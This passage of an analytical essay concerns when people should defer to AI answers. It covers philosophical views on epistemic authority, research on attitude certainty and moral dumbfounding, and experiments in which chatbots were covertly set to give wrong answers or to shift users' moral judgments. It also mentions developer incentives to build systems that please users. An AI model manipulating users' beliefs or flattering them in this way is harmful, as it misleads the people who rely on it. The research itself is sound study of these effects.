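An exam score is weaker evidence of broad ability for an AI system than for a person. A person who passes a medical exam can usually also do many things that were not on it, because people tend to acquire those abilities together. AI systems have a more uneven mix of skills. Karnatak and colleagues describe research on this "jagged frontier", in which a model does impressively on one task and fails unexpectedly on a closely related one, and the user may not notice that she has moved between them. A model's exam result is therefore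 good evidence of how it will answer questions like those on the exam, but rather weak evidence of how it will answer a patient's follow-up question. The result also applies only to the version tested, which the developer may since have replaced.

A layperson can often find out about an expert's interests even when she doesn't understand the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap, but a reader who knows nothing about cancer still has reason to treat the two kinds of study differently.

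Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems have an advantage here because they operate without social or economic pressures, though it also mentions the market pressure on companies to release products quickly. The developers who train these systems have revenue, competitors and reputations to think about. A company that earns more when users come back has a reason to build a system that pleases them, and it has a stake in what the system says about the company's products or AI regulation. These interests don't prove that any particular answer is biased. The developer presumably doesn't care whether the system says the water in a swimming pool rises or falls, but its interests do matter on other subjects. Since one company's model answers millions of people, any bias reaches all of them at once.

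Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can find out which of the expert's past answers were right because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works after the repair. A long run of such successes is unlikely to be luck, because there are so many wrong ways to repair an air conditioner.

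A good track record is as much a reason to trust a machine as a person. If a chatbot repeatedly tells you how to fix your spreadsheet and the spreadsheet then works, you have good reason to trust it about spreadsheets. You can't build up this kind of evidence for advice whose results never become clear. Machines have one advantage over people, which is that researchers can test them in bulk. A hospital can run an AI system on thousands of old scans whose outcomes it already knows, while a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right.

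Even a good record can mislead if it lumps different questions together. Suppose a system answers 72 of 80 routine medical questions correctly, but only 8 of 20 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but someone with an unusual illness should expect it to be right 40% of the time.

### Should the machine's answer replace your own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what a novice should do with her own opinion when she has good evidence that an adviser is more reliable than she is. Linda Zagzebski argues for preemption, the view that the authority's verdict should replace the novice's own reasons and not just be added to them. The novice still remembers her reasons but stops counting them, just as a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. Jennifer Lackey sets out this view and then argues against it in *Experts and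 Peer Disagreement* (2018).

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions, you are right on 60, and your errors are independent. You disagree on 44 questions, and the machine is right on 32 of those. If you always follow it, you get 80 right. If you give its opinion extra weight but still side with yourself in half of the disagreements, with no skill at choosing which half, you get 70.

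Zagzebski adds that rats are better at this than people. When a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the pattern.

Lackey defends a total-evidence view, on which an expert's testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh with your other evidence. She points out that Raz's argument doesn't require you to discard your own reasons. You would follow the machine just as often if you treated its answer as evidence strong enough to outweigh them.

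The example supports her. The machine is right on 32 of 44 questions (73%) when you disagree with it, and on 48 of 56 (86%) when you agree. You should give the machine's answer in both cases, but if you disregarded your own opinion, you would be 80% confident every time, which is too confident when you disagree and not confident enough when you agree.

Lackey's other objections concern authorities who say something outrageous. If a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, preemption seems to make it rational for her to believe him. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that somebody isn't an authority after all. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you would trust your own belief that this is a bad idea over the doctor's advice. Lackey answers that the advice seems outrageous only because of what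 else you know about pills, and preemption tells you to set that knowledge aside. This seems right, since preemption needs an exception for outrageous claims and you can't tell when the exception applies without weighing evidence.

Lackey also thinks people could do better than the rats by following an authority except when they are certain that it is wrong. Whether they would depends on how reliable their certainty is. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were right only 55% of the time when they felt at least 90% sure. If they had overruled an independent adviser with 80% accuracy whenever they felt that sure, the adviser would have been right in 77% of the cases where they overruled it. An accountant who is certain about a tax rule will usually do better than this. But people who take advice usually give their own opinion too much weight, and for them "just follow it"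 can be a useful rule of thumb even though it is wrong as a theory of evidence.

Lackey recommends thinking of experts as advisers, like expert witnesses at a trial, and not as authorities. A good adviser explains things clearly, listens and answers questions, and a layperson can recognize these qualities even when she can't tell who is right. Lackey says an expert must also be reliable, but the qualities a layperson can recognize are little help in judging whether a chatbot is reliable. The chatbot that misled the woman with the canoe gave a clear explanation and answered her objection patiently.

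### Artificial epistemic authorities

Philosophers have started to ask whether an AI system could be the authority in this dispute. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) considers the arguments on both sides. His later reply to a critic, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, uses "artificial epistemic authorities" for language models and other AI systems that function as epistemic authorities. Lange thinks some systems might qualify if authority depends on being more reliable and better placed to know, rather than on having beliefs.

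Lange borrows a definition on which a source is an authority for a particular person on a particular subject. The source must be much better placed than the person and able to help her, and she must correctly believe that it is. A chatbot could then be an authority on tax for a schoolteacher but not for a tax lawyer. The definition is sensible, but the schoolteacher can't use it to check whether her belief about the chatbot is true. For that, she still has to rely on Goldman's five sources of evidence.

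Lange rejects preemption for machines because he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger in their case. A system that is usually right can come to seem infallible, so users assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It may also shape what they read, which makes its mistakes harder to discover. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output is left with none. This last objection applies to a system that labels a scan without comment, but chatbots give plenty of reasons, and the user can't tell whether they are good.

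Instead, Lange proposes that people should defer to an artificial authority unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- the question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider

Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but it works more like preemption with exceptions, because users defer if they find that none of the conditions holds. That makes it easier to follow than Bayes' theorem. It also gives sensible results in simple cases. For example, if two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time disagree, each answer is 50% likely, so the user has no reason to defer to either.

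The conditions are harder to apply to a general chatbot than to a specialized system. An AI that reads one kind of medical scan can have a well-defined field. Lange thinks such systems come close to deserving deference when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. A chatbot will answer questions in any field, and the user often can't tell where it stops being reliable. If she has a reason that the chatbot's answer may not account for, Lange suggests telling the chatbot and asking again. The woman with the canoe did that and got another fluent reply. Lange concludes that few current systems easily meet the requirements for authority.

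### Can something without beliefs be an authority?

Some philosophers think no language model could qualify, however accurate it became. Moti Mizrahi, in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), argues that these systems cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. "Bullshit" here is a philosophical term for speech produced without concern for its truth. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), hold that accurate predictions don't make a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding. They allow AI only a weak kind of authority, in certain contexts.

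In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc base a similar conclusion on how language models work. A model repeatedly picks a likely next piece of text, and in their view nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. They say a bigger model becomes more fluent without forming beliefs about the world. Someone who reads its answer then feels she knows something, although nobody has judged whether the answer is true.

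The functional reply is that a layperson needs a source to be right, and that a source can be right without believing anything. In Lackey's example, a creationist teacher doesn't believe that humans evolved from earlier species, but she correctly teaches that they did, and her pupils can learn it from her. Goldman's formula, applied to answers, doesn't require belief either, only that the adviser is more likely to give an answer when it is true than when it is false. Karnatak and colleagues likewise judge AI systems by how their outputs function, without assuming that the systems know or believe anything.

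A sceptic could respond that the teacher passes on what biologists believed and had evidence for. A language model also draws on the writing of people who had evidence, but it can combine what they wrote into a statement that none of them made. This difference affects how far to extend a track record. If you know that a source got 80% of the test questions right but not why, you may not be able to predict where it will stop being right, so you should be careful with a question unlike those on the test. The difference doesn't change the 80% score, though, and you can't work out how many of a model's answers are correct from Quattrociocchi and colleagues' account of how it produces them.

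Lange's own defence of the functional view is weaker. He argues that because AI systems already seem to serve as epistemic authorities, we should reject definitions that require an authority to have beliefs. Anyone who accepts such a definition will say that the systems only seem to be authorities.

A doctor who gives careless advice can lose her licence, which gives her a motive to be careful and gives patients a reason to trust her before they know her record. A chatbot isn't accountable in this way, and although courts and regulators can hold its developer responsible for some mistakes, users often won't know which ones. They therefore have less reason than a patient to trust an answer in advance, and should want better evidence of accuracy before relying on it. People have always relied on some sources that nobody can punish, such as printed tables of eclipses, because their predictions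 proved accurate.

Part of this dispute is about who can be called an "authority". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, expresses doubt that stretching such concepts to fit AI does much to answer the important questions. Even if Mizrahi is right that a chatbot can never be an authority, the schoolteacher with a tax question still has to decide how likely its answer is to be correct, and a record of its answers to similar questions would help her just as much.

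## What failing to refute an argument does to confidence

When the woman with the canoe runs out of objections, she can keep her answer or switch to the chatbot's. Either way, the argument may change how sure she is of the answer she ends up with. Social psychologists studied such changes long before chatbots existed, mostly by giving students written messages attributed to people. They studied attitudes, meaning opinions for or against something, and call a person's confidence that her attitude is right "attitude certainty".

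In a 1996 telephone survey, John Bassili asked people for their opinions on three issues and then gave them an argument against each one. The surer people were of an opinion, the less they changed it. An argument that doesn't change someone's opinion can therefore still affect how she responds to the next argument, if it leaves her more or less sure.

### People who think they held out

Tormala and Petty (2004), in *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty*, describe experiments they had published two years earlier. Undergraduates heard that their university might make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. They read a message in favour of the exam, which argued for example that graduates' starting salaries would go up, and listed the counterarguments they could think of. Everyone read the same message, but the researchers told some students that it contained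 the university's strongest arguments and told others that the arguments were weak. A control group read an unrelated article. In the first experiment, the average ratings were:

| What the students read | Attitude to the exam | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | 4.82 | 5.10 |
| Message labelled weak | 4.91 | 4.33 |
| Message labelled strong | 5.03 | 6.16 |

The message hardly changed anyone's opinion of the exam. But students who thought they had resisted the strongest arguments were more certain of their opinion than the control group, by just over half a standard deviation. The lower certainty in the "weak" group could be due to chance. In a second experiment, certainty rose less, from 4.83 to 5.39. In another, students read a second message with new arguments about 15 minutes after the first. Those who had resisted the "strong" message barely changed their opinion, while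 the others changed theirs significantly.

Students' counterarguments were similar in number and quality whichever label they saw. Tormala and Petty explain the difference in certainty by metacognition, or how people think about their own thinking. In their account, a student who notices that an apparently strong argument hasn't changed her mind infers that her opinion must be right, because such an argument would have changed a wrong opinion. If she thinks the argument was weak, she has little reason to become more certain. In a further experiment, certainty rose only among students whom the researchers had led to believe they had resisted.

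This inference is sound only if the student would probably have been persuaded if she were wrong. These students were told to look for counterarguments, and they had an obvious motive to oppose an exam that could stop them graduating. They would probably have resisted the argument whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to become more confident.

Tormala and Petty published two more sets of studies in 2004 on when the effect occurs. In one, students became more certain after arguing against a message from a source with high expertise, but not when the same position came from a source with low expertise. In the other, certainty rose mainly among people who thought hard about the message, either because the situation encouraged it or because they tended to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called "need for cognition").

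*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), a later test by other researchers, supports part of the account. In it, 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients read a message against it and wrote down their thoughts. Regardless of what they had written, a computer then told them that their thoughts had either refuted the message very well or supported their own opinion well. Among students who believed they had refuted the message, certainty averaged 7.0 out of 9 for those who thought its arguments were strong and 6.1 for those who thought the arguments were weak. Among students who believed they had only supported their own side, the perceived strength of the arguments made no significant difference. Every student read the message, so the experiment can't show whether refuting strong arguments raised certainty or refuting weak ones lowered it.

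### People who think they argued badly

In all of these experiments, the people who became surer thought they had answered the argument. The same account predicts that someone who keeps her opinion but can't defend it will become less sure.

Tormala and Petty tested this with the exam message. Students rated their attitudes and certainty, read the message and typed in their counterarguments. A computer program then told each student, at random, that their counterarguments were strong or weak, supposedly based on a comparison with those of earlier students. Neither group changed its opinion of the exam, but students told their counterarguments were weak became significantly less sure of their opinion. Those told theirs were strong stayed about as sure as before. Their certainty had started at about 7 out of 9, which left little room for an increase.

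In four experiments on this effect, published in 2006, Tormala, Clarkson and Petty found that people who thought they had resisted a message badly were also easier to persuade the next time. A researcher who only compared opinions before and after the first message would have concluded that the message had failed.

Losing confidence is reasonable if the feedback is accurate, because a person who learns that her best objections are poor also learns something about how well supported her opinion is. But in these experiments the feedback was random, and the students had no way to check it.

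### People who try to resist and fail

Rucker and Petty (2004) found that people who looked for faults in a very persuasive message and had trouble finding any were surer of their new opinion than people who had thought about the message more objectively. Both groups had changed their minds by the same amount.

The likely reason is that they believed they had looked at both sides. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of this research, argues that people feel surer of an opinion when the information behind it seems accurate and complete. Someone who has searched for faults and found none may conclude that there are none. In another experiment the review describes, people became surer of their opinion of a mountain bike when the advertisement merely suggested that its source had considered both positive and negative reactions.

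People can feel they have checked something thoroughly when they haven't. The review cites a study of responses to a toothpaste advertisement. Compared with rested people, mentally tired people thought they had read the advertisement more thoroughly and were surer of their opinions afterwards. People also become more confident as they get more information, even when it doesn't make them more accurate. They often fail to notice that something relevant is missing unless somebody points it out.

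If the result carries over to factual questions, a woman who argues with the chatbot about the canoe and then gives in will be surer of the false answer than a woman who accepts it without arguing. Her extra certainty is justified only to the extent that she was likely to find the flaw. Most people can think of sensible objections to a bicycle advertisement, so failing to find any is some evidence that its claims are sound. But few people can find the flaw in an argument about displaced water, so being surer after failing to find it is mostly a mistake.

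Being surer of an opinion doesn't always make it harder to change. According to *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. A person can be quite sure that her feelings about something are mixed and still be open to persuasion.

### Moral dumbfounding

People sometimes keep a judgment even after they say they have no reasons left for it. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) gave this behaviour its name. In its best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked 31 undergraduates whether this was OK and then argued against anyone who said no. The interviewer could answer objections about inbreeding by pointing to the contraception, and objections about emotional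 harm by saying that none occurred. Approval rose from 20% to 32%. Many who still disapproved said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

Jonathan Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments usually come from a quick emotional reaction, in this case disgust, and that people look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, refuting the reasons shouldn't change the judgment much.

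Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, object that many of the students probably had reasons that the interviewer refused to count. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences averaged 20. A student who doesn't believe the story's claim that the act was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn it.

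They then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students. Of the 21 who disapproved, 17 gave at least one reason that the interviewer's argument didn't address. For example, some said the siblings could have been hurt, which is a fair objection even if nobody was, just as drunk driving is wrong even when everyone gets home safely. None of the students who heard the argument changed their verdict. After hearing that no harm had occurred or would occur, 15 of the 17 withdrew one or more of those reasons, yet all 21 still said afterwards that they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

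In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason to object because they accepted that the act was harmless and thought harmless acts aren't wrong. Of 53 students, 14 met both conditions, and 10 of these had not objected to the act. The other 4 had said it was not OK, but after interviews only one still condemned it without being able to justify this. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, but most of the 53 couldn't have counted as dumbfounded, so the low rate of objection among the 14 is more telling.

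This isn't quite conclusive, since some students may have expected harm only because the act already felt wrong to them. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that a sincere belief about harm is still a reason.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found more dumbfounding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, they note that the famous study had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that nobody had directly replicated it. In two versions of one of their studies, they classified 20% and 16% of participants as dumbfounded, or 32% and 24% if they included people who simply declared that the act was wrong. The higher figures are doubtful because when Royzman and colleagues asked six students to explain declarations of this kind, all six were appealing to a moral rule.

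People keep moral judgments after losing an argument about them, but they usually seem to have some reasons. The interviews also show that people can easily drop a good reason when a confident questioner says it is irrelevant. A chatbot user who types "I can't answer that" may have run out of reasons, or she may just want to end the conversation.

### Arguing with a machine and losing

The students who read about the exam wrote down their counterarguments and nobody argued back, so the researchers had to invent feedback to make some of them feel they had argued badly. A chatbot can answer every objection without conceding, so people who argue with one will seldom feel they have won. If the metacognitive account applies, many of those who keep their answer will be less sure of it afterwards and easier to persuade next time. A chatbot that praises its users' objections might have the opposite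 effect, since being told that their counterarguments were strong kept students' certainty high.

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions directly with an AI system. The closest evidence comes from *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). Participants reported their beliefs before and after seeing an AI's response to a factual claim or a matter of opinion. They switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases, and in another 9% they kept their side but believed it less strongly after the AI disagreed. These shifts fit the account, but they could also occur if people reasonably gave the AI's view some weight. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how well people think they have argued, as Tormala and Petty did. Some of the movement may also be noise, because people moved away from the AI's view in 19% of cases.

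Researchers also appear not to have tested the prediction from Rucker and Petty that people who argue and lose will hold the machine's answer more firmly than people who never argued. In a fairly simple test, they could ask half of the participants to look for faults in what a chatbot says and the other half just to consider it, then ask everyone who switched how sure they were of their new answer. They could also ask whether participants had argued against the chatbot's points in their heads, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, already does.

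Jones and colleagues found that participants with a higher need for cognition, meaning a greater enjoyment of thinking hard, were harder for an AI assistant to persuade. Participants who rated themselves as more experienced in a subject were more accurate and more confident about it, but they were no better at resisting the assistant's arguments. In the 2004 studies, the people who became more certain after resisting an argument were also those who enjoy thinking hard. If both findings hold for the same people, careful thinkers will keep more of their right answers but also grow more confident in some of their wrong ones.

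In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot changed nothing. Moral dumbfounding suggests that people should be especially hard to argue out of moral judgments, and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a machine could do it. Moral judgments depend heavily on emotion, arguments without emotional force often fail to change them, and people see AI systems as detached. The chatbot study is small, and ratings before and after a conversation can't show whether anyone had run out of reasons, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply cling to their moral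 judgments whatever a machine says.

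## Experiments in which people take a machine's advice

The students who read about the exam already had an opinion to defend. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only a vague idea of the answer, so she may have no opinion to defend when she decides whether to use the reply. In 2026, two research teams published experiments on what people do when the reply is wrong. One team used puzzles whose answers people could have checked with a little arithmetic, and the other used film trivia that most people couldn't check from memory but could leave unanswered.

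### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Everyone got seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. A Czech news report on the research, ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, gives an example. If five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long would 100 AIs need to write 100 programs? The right answer is five minutes, because each AI writes one program in that time and all 100 work at once. The tempting wrong answer is 100 minutes.

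In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 had OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot next to each puzzle. They could ignore it or ask it anything. If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% right when it was set to give the wrong one. These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, which were almost half of the total.

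The chatbot also raised people's confidence to an average of 77 out of 100, 12 points higher than that of people working alone. Those whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, only 5 points more than people working alone.

People in this experiment could have refuted the wrong answers. Shaw says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that checking takes only a little work. Nave adds that whether people do such work often depends on motivation, not ability. Most people would multiply 1,347 by 12 for $100, but many wouldn't bother for nothing. The experiments therefore show how often people skip a check they could make, and people may respond differently when they have no way to check.

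### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

News reports differ on how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* gives 80%, and ČT24 gives more than 70%. Both figures come from the paper. People followed 79.8% of wrong answers in the first experiment and 73.2% in all three combined.

Both percentages count only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, they opened it on 53% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer. They followed its answer on 80% of those, or about 42% of all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer.

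Even the 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was always the one that people tend to think of themselves. Seeing that answer reduced the number of right answers by roughly 27 for every 100 puzzles. This estimate assumes that wrong answers did no harm on puzzles where people left the chat closed, so the whole drop from 45.8% to 31.5% comes from the 53% of puzzles where they opened it. In most of the other cases where people followed the wrong answer, they would probably have made the same mistake alone.

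Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, which means deliberately using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, they counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. By this measure, someone who thinks hard about the explanation for a wrong answer and finds it convincing has surrendered, as the woman with the canoe would have if she had switched. The measure leaves out anyone who copies a right answer without reading the explanation. The 73% therefore measures how often people gave the wrong answer after seeing it, and is weaker evidence of how often they stopped thinking.

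### Trust, time pressure and pay

People who said they trusted AI more used the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how the session had gone. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard opened the chat less often, but when they did open it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting wrong answers. In the combined data from all three experiments, they did reject wrong answers more often.

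In the second experiment, 485 people did the puzzles, about half of them with only 30 seconds for each. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. People under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. They didn't follow wrong answers more often than people with unlimited time, but those who rejected one were less likely to find the right answer themselves.

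In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether money and feedback could make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw from the chatbot, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything it said. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both. The feedback could reveal the chatbot's mistakes, which the other group had to spot for themselves.

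### How accurate the chatbot has to be

Teddy Downey, who interviewed the two researchers for The Capitol Forum, told them that the paper made him think people are "dumber" when they use AI. Nave was wary of the word and said that when the AI is right, it makes sense to surrender to it. The paper's averages can be used to work out how often it has to be right. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, people who have access to it will on average get

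71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

of the puzzles right. This equals the 45.8% that people managed alone when p is about 36%. (The paper's summary rounds the changes in accuracy to +25 and −15 points, which gives 37.5%.) If the chatbot is right more often than that, having it raises average accuracy. The third experiment allows the same calculation:

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
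|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The figures for working alone in the third experiment come from only one puzzle per person, so the last two break-even points are rough.

Someone who always copied the chatbot would match its accuracy, so she would gain only if it was more accurate than she was. The break-even points in the table are about 10 points lower than people's own accuracy, which suggests that participants used the chatbot with some skill. They may have consulted it mainly on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway, and they rejected some of its mistakes.

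Deferring to the chatbot was therefore not irrational as a general policy. In the first experiment, even a chatbot rigged to be wrong half the time raised average accuracy by about 5 points. Participants had no particular reason to suspect the rigging, and an ordinary chatbot would have been well above the break-even point if it solved most of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

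Participants could have gained much more from the chatbot if they had been better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a small difference for puzzles that take a minute to check. They may have had little reason to check, though, since only the third experiment paid people for correct answers.

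How accurate a machine must be to help someone also depends on that person's skill. The people who got pay and feedback solved 64% of the puzzles alone, and a chatbot that was right half the time did not help them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, some of the strongest quiz teams ignored too much correct advice, and some of the weakest accepted too much wrong advice. Teams of medium skill struck the best balance.

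The break-even calculation leaves out any effect on people's abilities. Nave worries that people who let a machine do their thinking will slowly get worse at thinking. An experiment with seven puzzles can't measure this, so it can't rule out that a chatbot raises accuracy today but makes people more dependent on it later.

### Film questions chosen so that the AI would be wrong

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would rather have given no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and people could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

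The researchers chose such details because they rarely appear in text, so a language model is likely to make something up. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time, as they intended. When an AI usually gives good answers, a researcher can't tell whether people who stop thinking for themselves are deferring too much or sensibly dividing the work. Delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people follow an AI that is nearly always wrong.

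In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers they had recorded from it earlier. This time the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%.

The other three experiments also used recorded answers. In each one, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining:

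| How people got the advice | Payment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

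In these three experiments, unpaid participants with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, against 27.5% for those without it. So the AI replaced correct answers that people would have given on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

Unpaid participants seem to have copied the AI nearly all the time. The paper describes the recorded answers as incorrect, but one of the 18 (a green turtle) is correct under its answer key, and perhaps a second (a white uniform with blue trim, since the key allows "white"). Someone who copied every answer would be right on 6% to 11% of the questions, about the same as the unpaid participants with AI.

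Among people who were not paid, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings support a simpler explanation. People who are 76% confident have no reason to say "I don't know", even if their threshold hasn't changed. To establish that the threshold fell, the researchers would have to show that people with AI answer at confidence levels at which people without it decline to.

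Participants won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile if they had more than an even chance of being right. Paid participants with AI reported confidence of about 74. Given that confidence, it made sense to answer, and their mistake was to be so confident. The mistake was expensive relative to the stakes. In the version with advice on request and no confidence ratings, the payment rule implies an average loss over six questions of about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it, while someone who wrote "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

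Participants also didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Most people's experience with chatbots would lead them to expect a decent answer about a well-known film. The experiment shows that participants deferred to the AI even though it was unreliable on these questions, but it can't show that they had no good reason to expect reliable answers.

Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway toward a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to hand over the judgment altogether. The comparison is limited because someone who guesses a man's weight has her own number to adjust, while someone who has no idea what Agatha's hair looks like in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* has nothing to average with the advice. None of the five experiments included a group who got the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine, so they can't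 show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

### What payment changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They registered the second prediction before collecting the data, but none of the three experiments supported it. In the version with advice on request and no confidence ratings, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The proportional increase was larger for people with AI, whose rate rose from 2% to 8%.

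Payment seems to have made people rely on the AI less. When participants had to request advice, those who were paid requested it on an average of 4.9 out of six questions, compared with 5.4 for those who were not. In the next experiment, which added a reminder of the payment rule to every question, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Paid participants also got more questions right. Even when everyone saw the advice automatically, payment doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so paid participants must have overruled the AI more often as well as consulting it less.

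Perhaps some participants had a reasonable idea of the answer and, when errors cost them money, trusted it over the AI's. The researchers didn't record whether people used other sources, so participants may instead have looked up the answers when there was money to be made. That seems less likely, because people without AI could have looked things up too, and in the last two experiments payment did not improve their accuracy.

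Even with payment and reminders, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. The sums were tiny, and nobody has shown whether a larger loss or a threat to someone's reputation would close the gap.

### Advice that nobody asked for

The last experiment showed people the AI's advice without their asking, much as a search engine does when it puts an AI summary above its results. Among unpaid participants, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, about the same as when people had to ask for the advice. However, unpaid participants in the previous experiment had requested the AI's answer on 88% of the questions, so showing it automatically only slightly increased how often people saw it. The effect could be different for people who would never have consulted an AI.

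Shaw warns in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that showing people an AI-generated answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. The distinction matters for his own subject, because people who choose to open a chat differ from those who don't. In the film experiments, though, a live AI, recorded answers on request and answers shown automatically all reduced "I don't know" responses to 6% or less among unpaid participants.

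### What a more accurate AI would change

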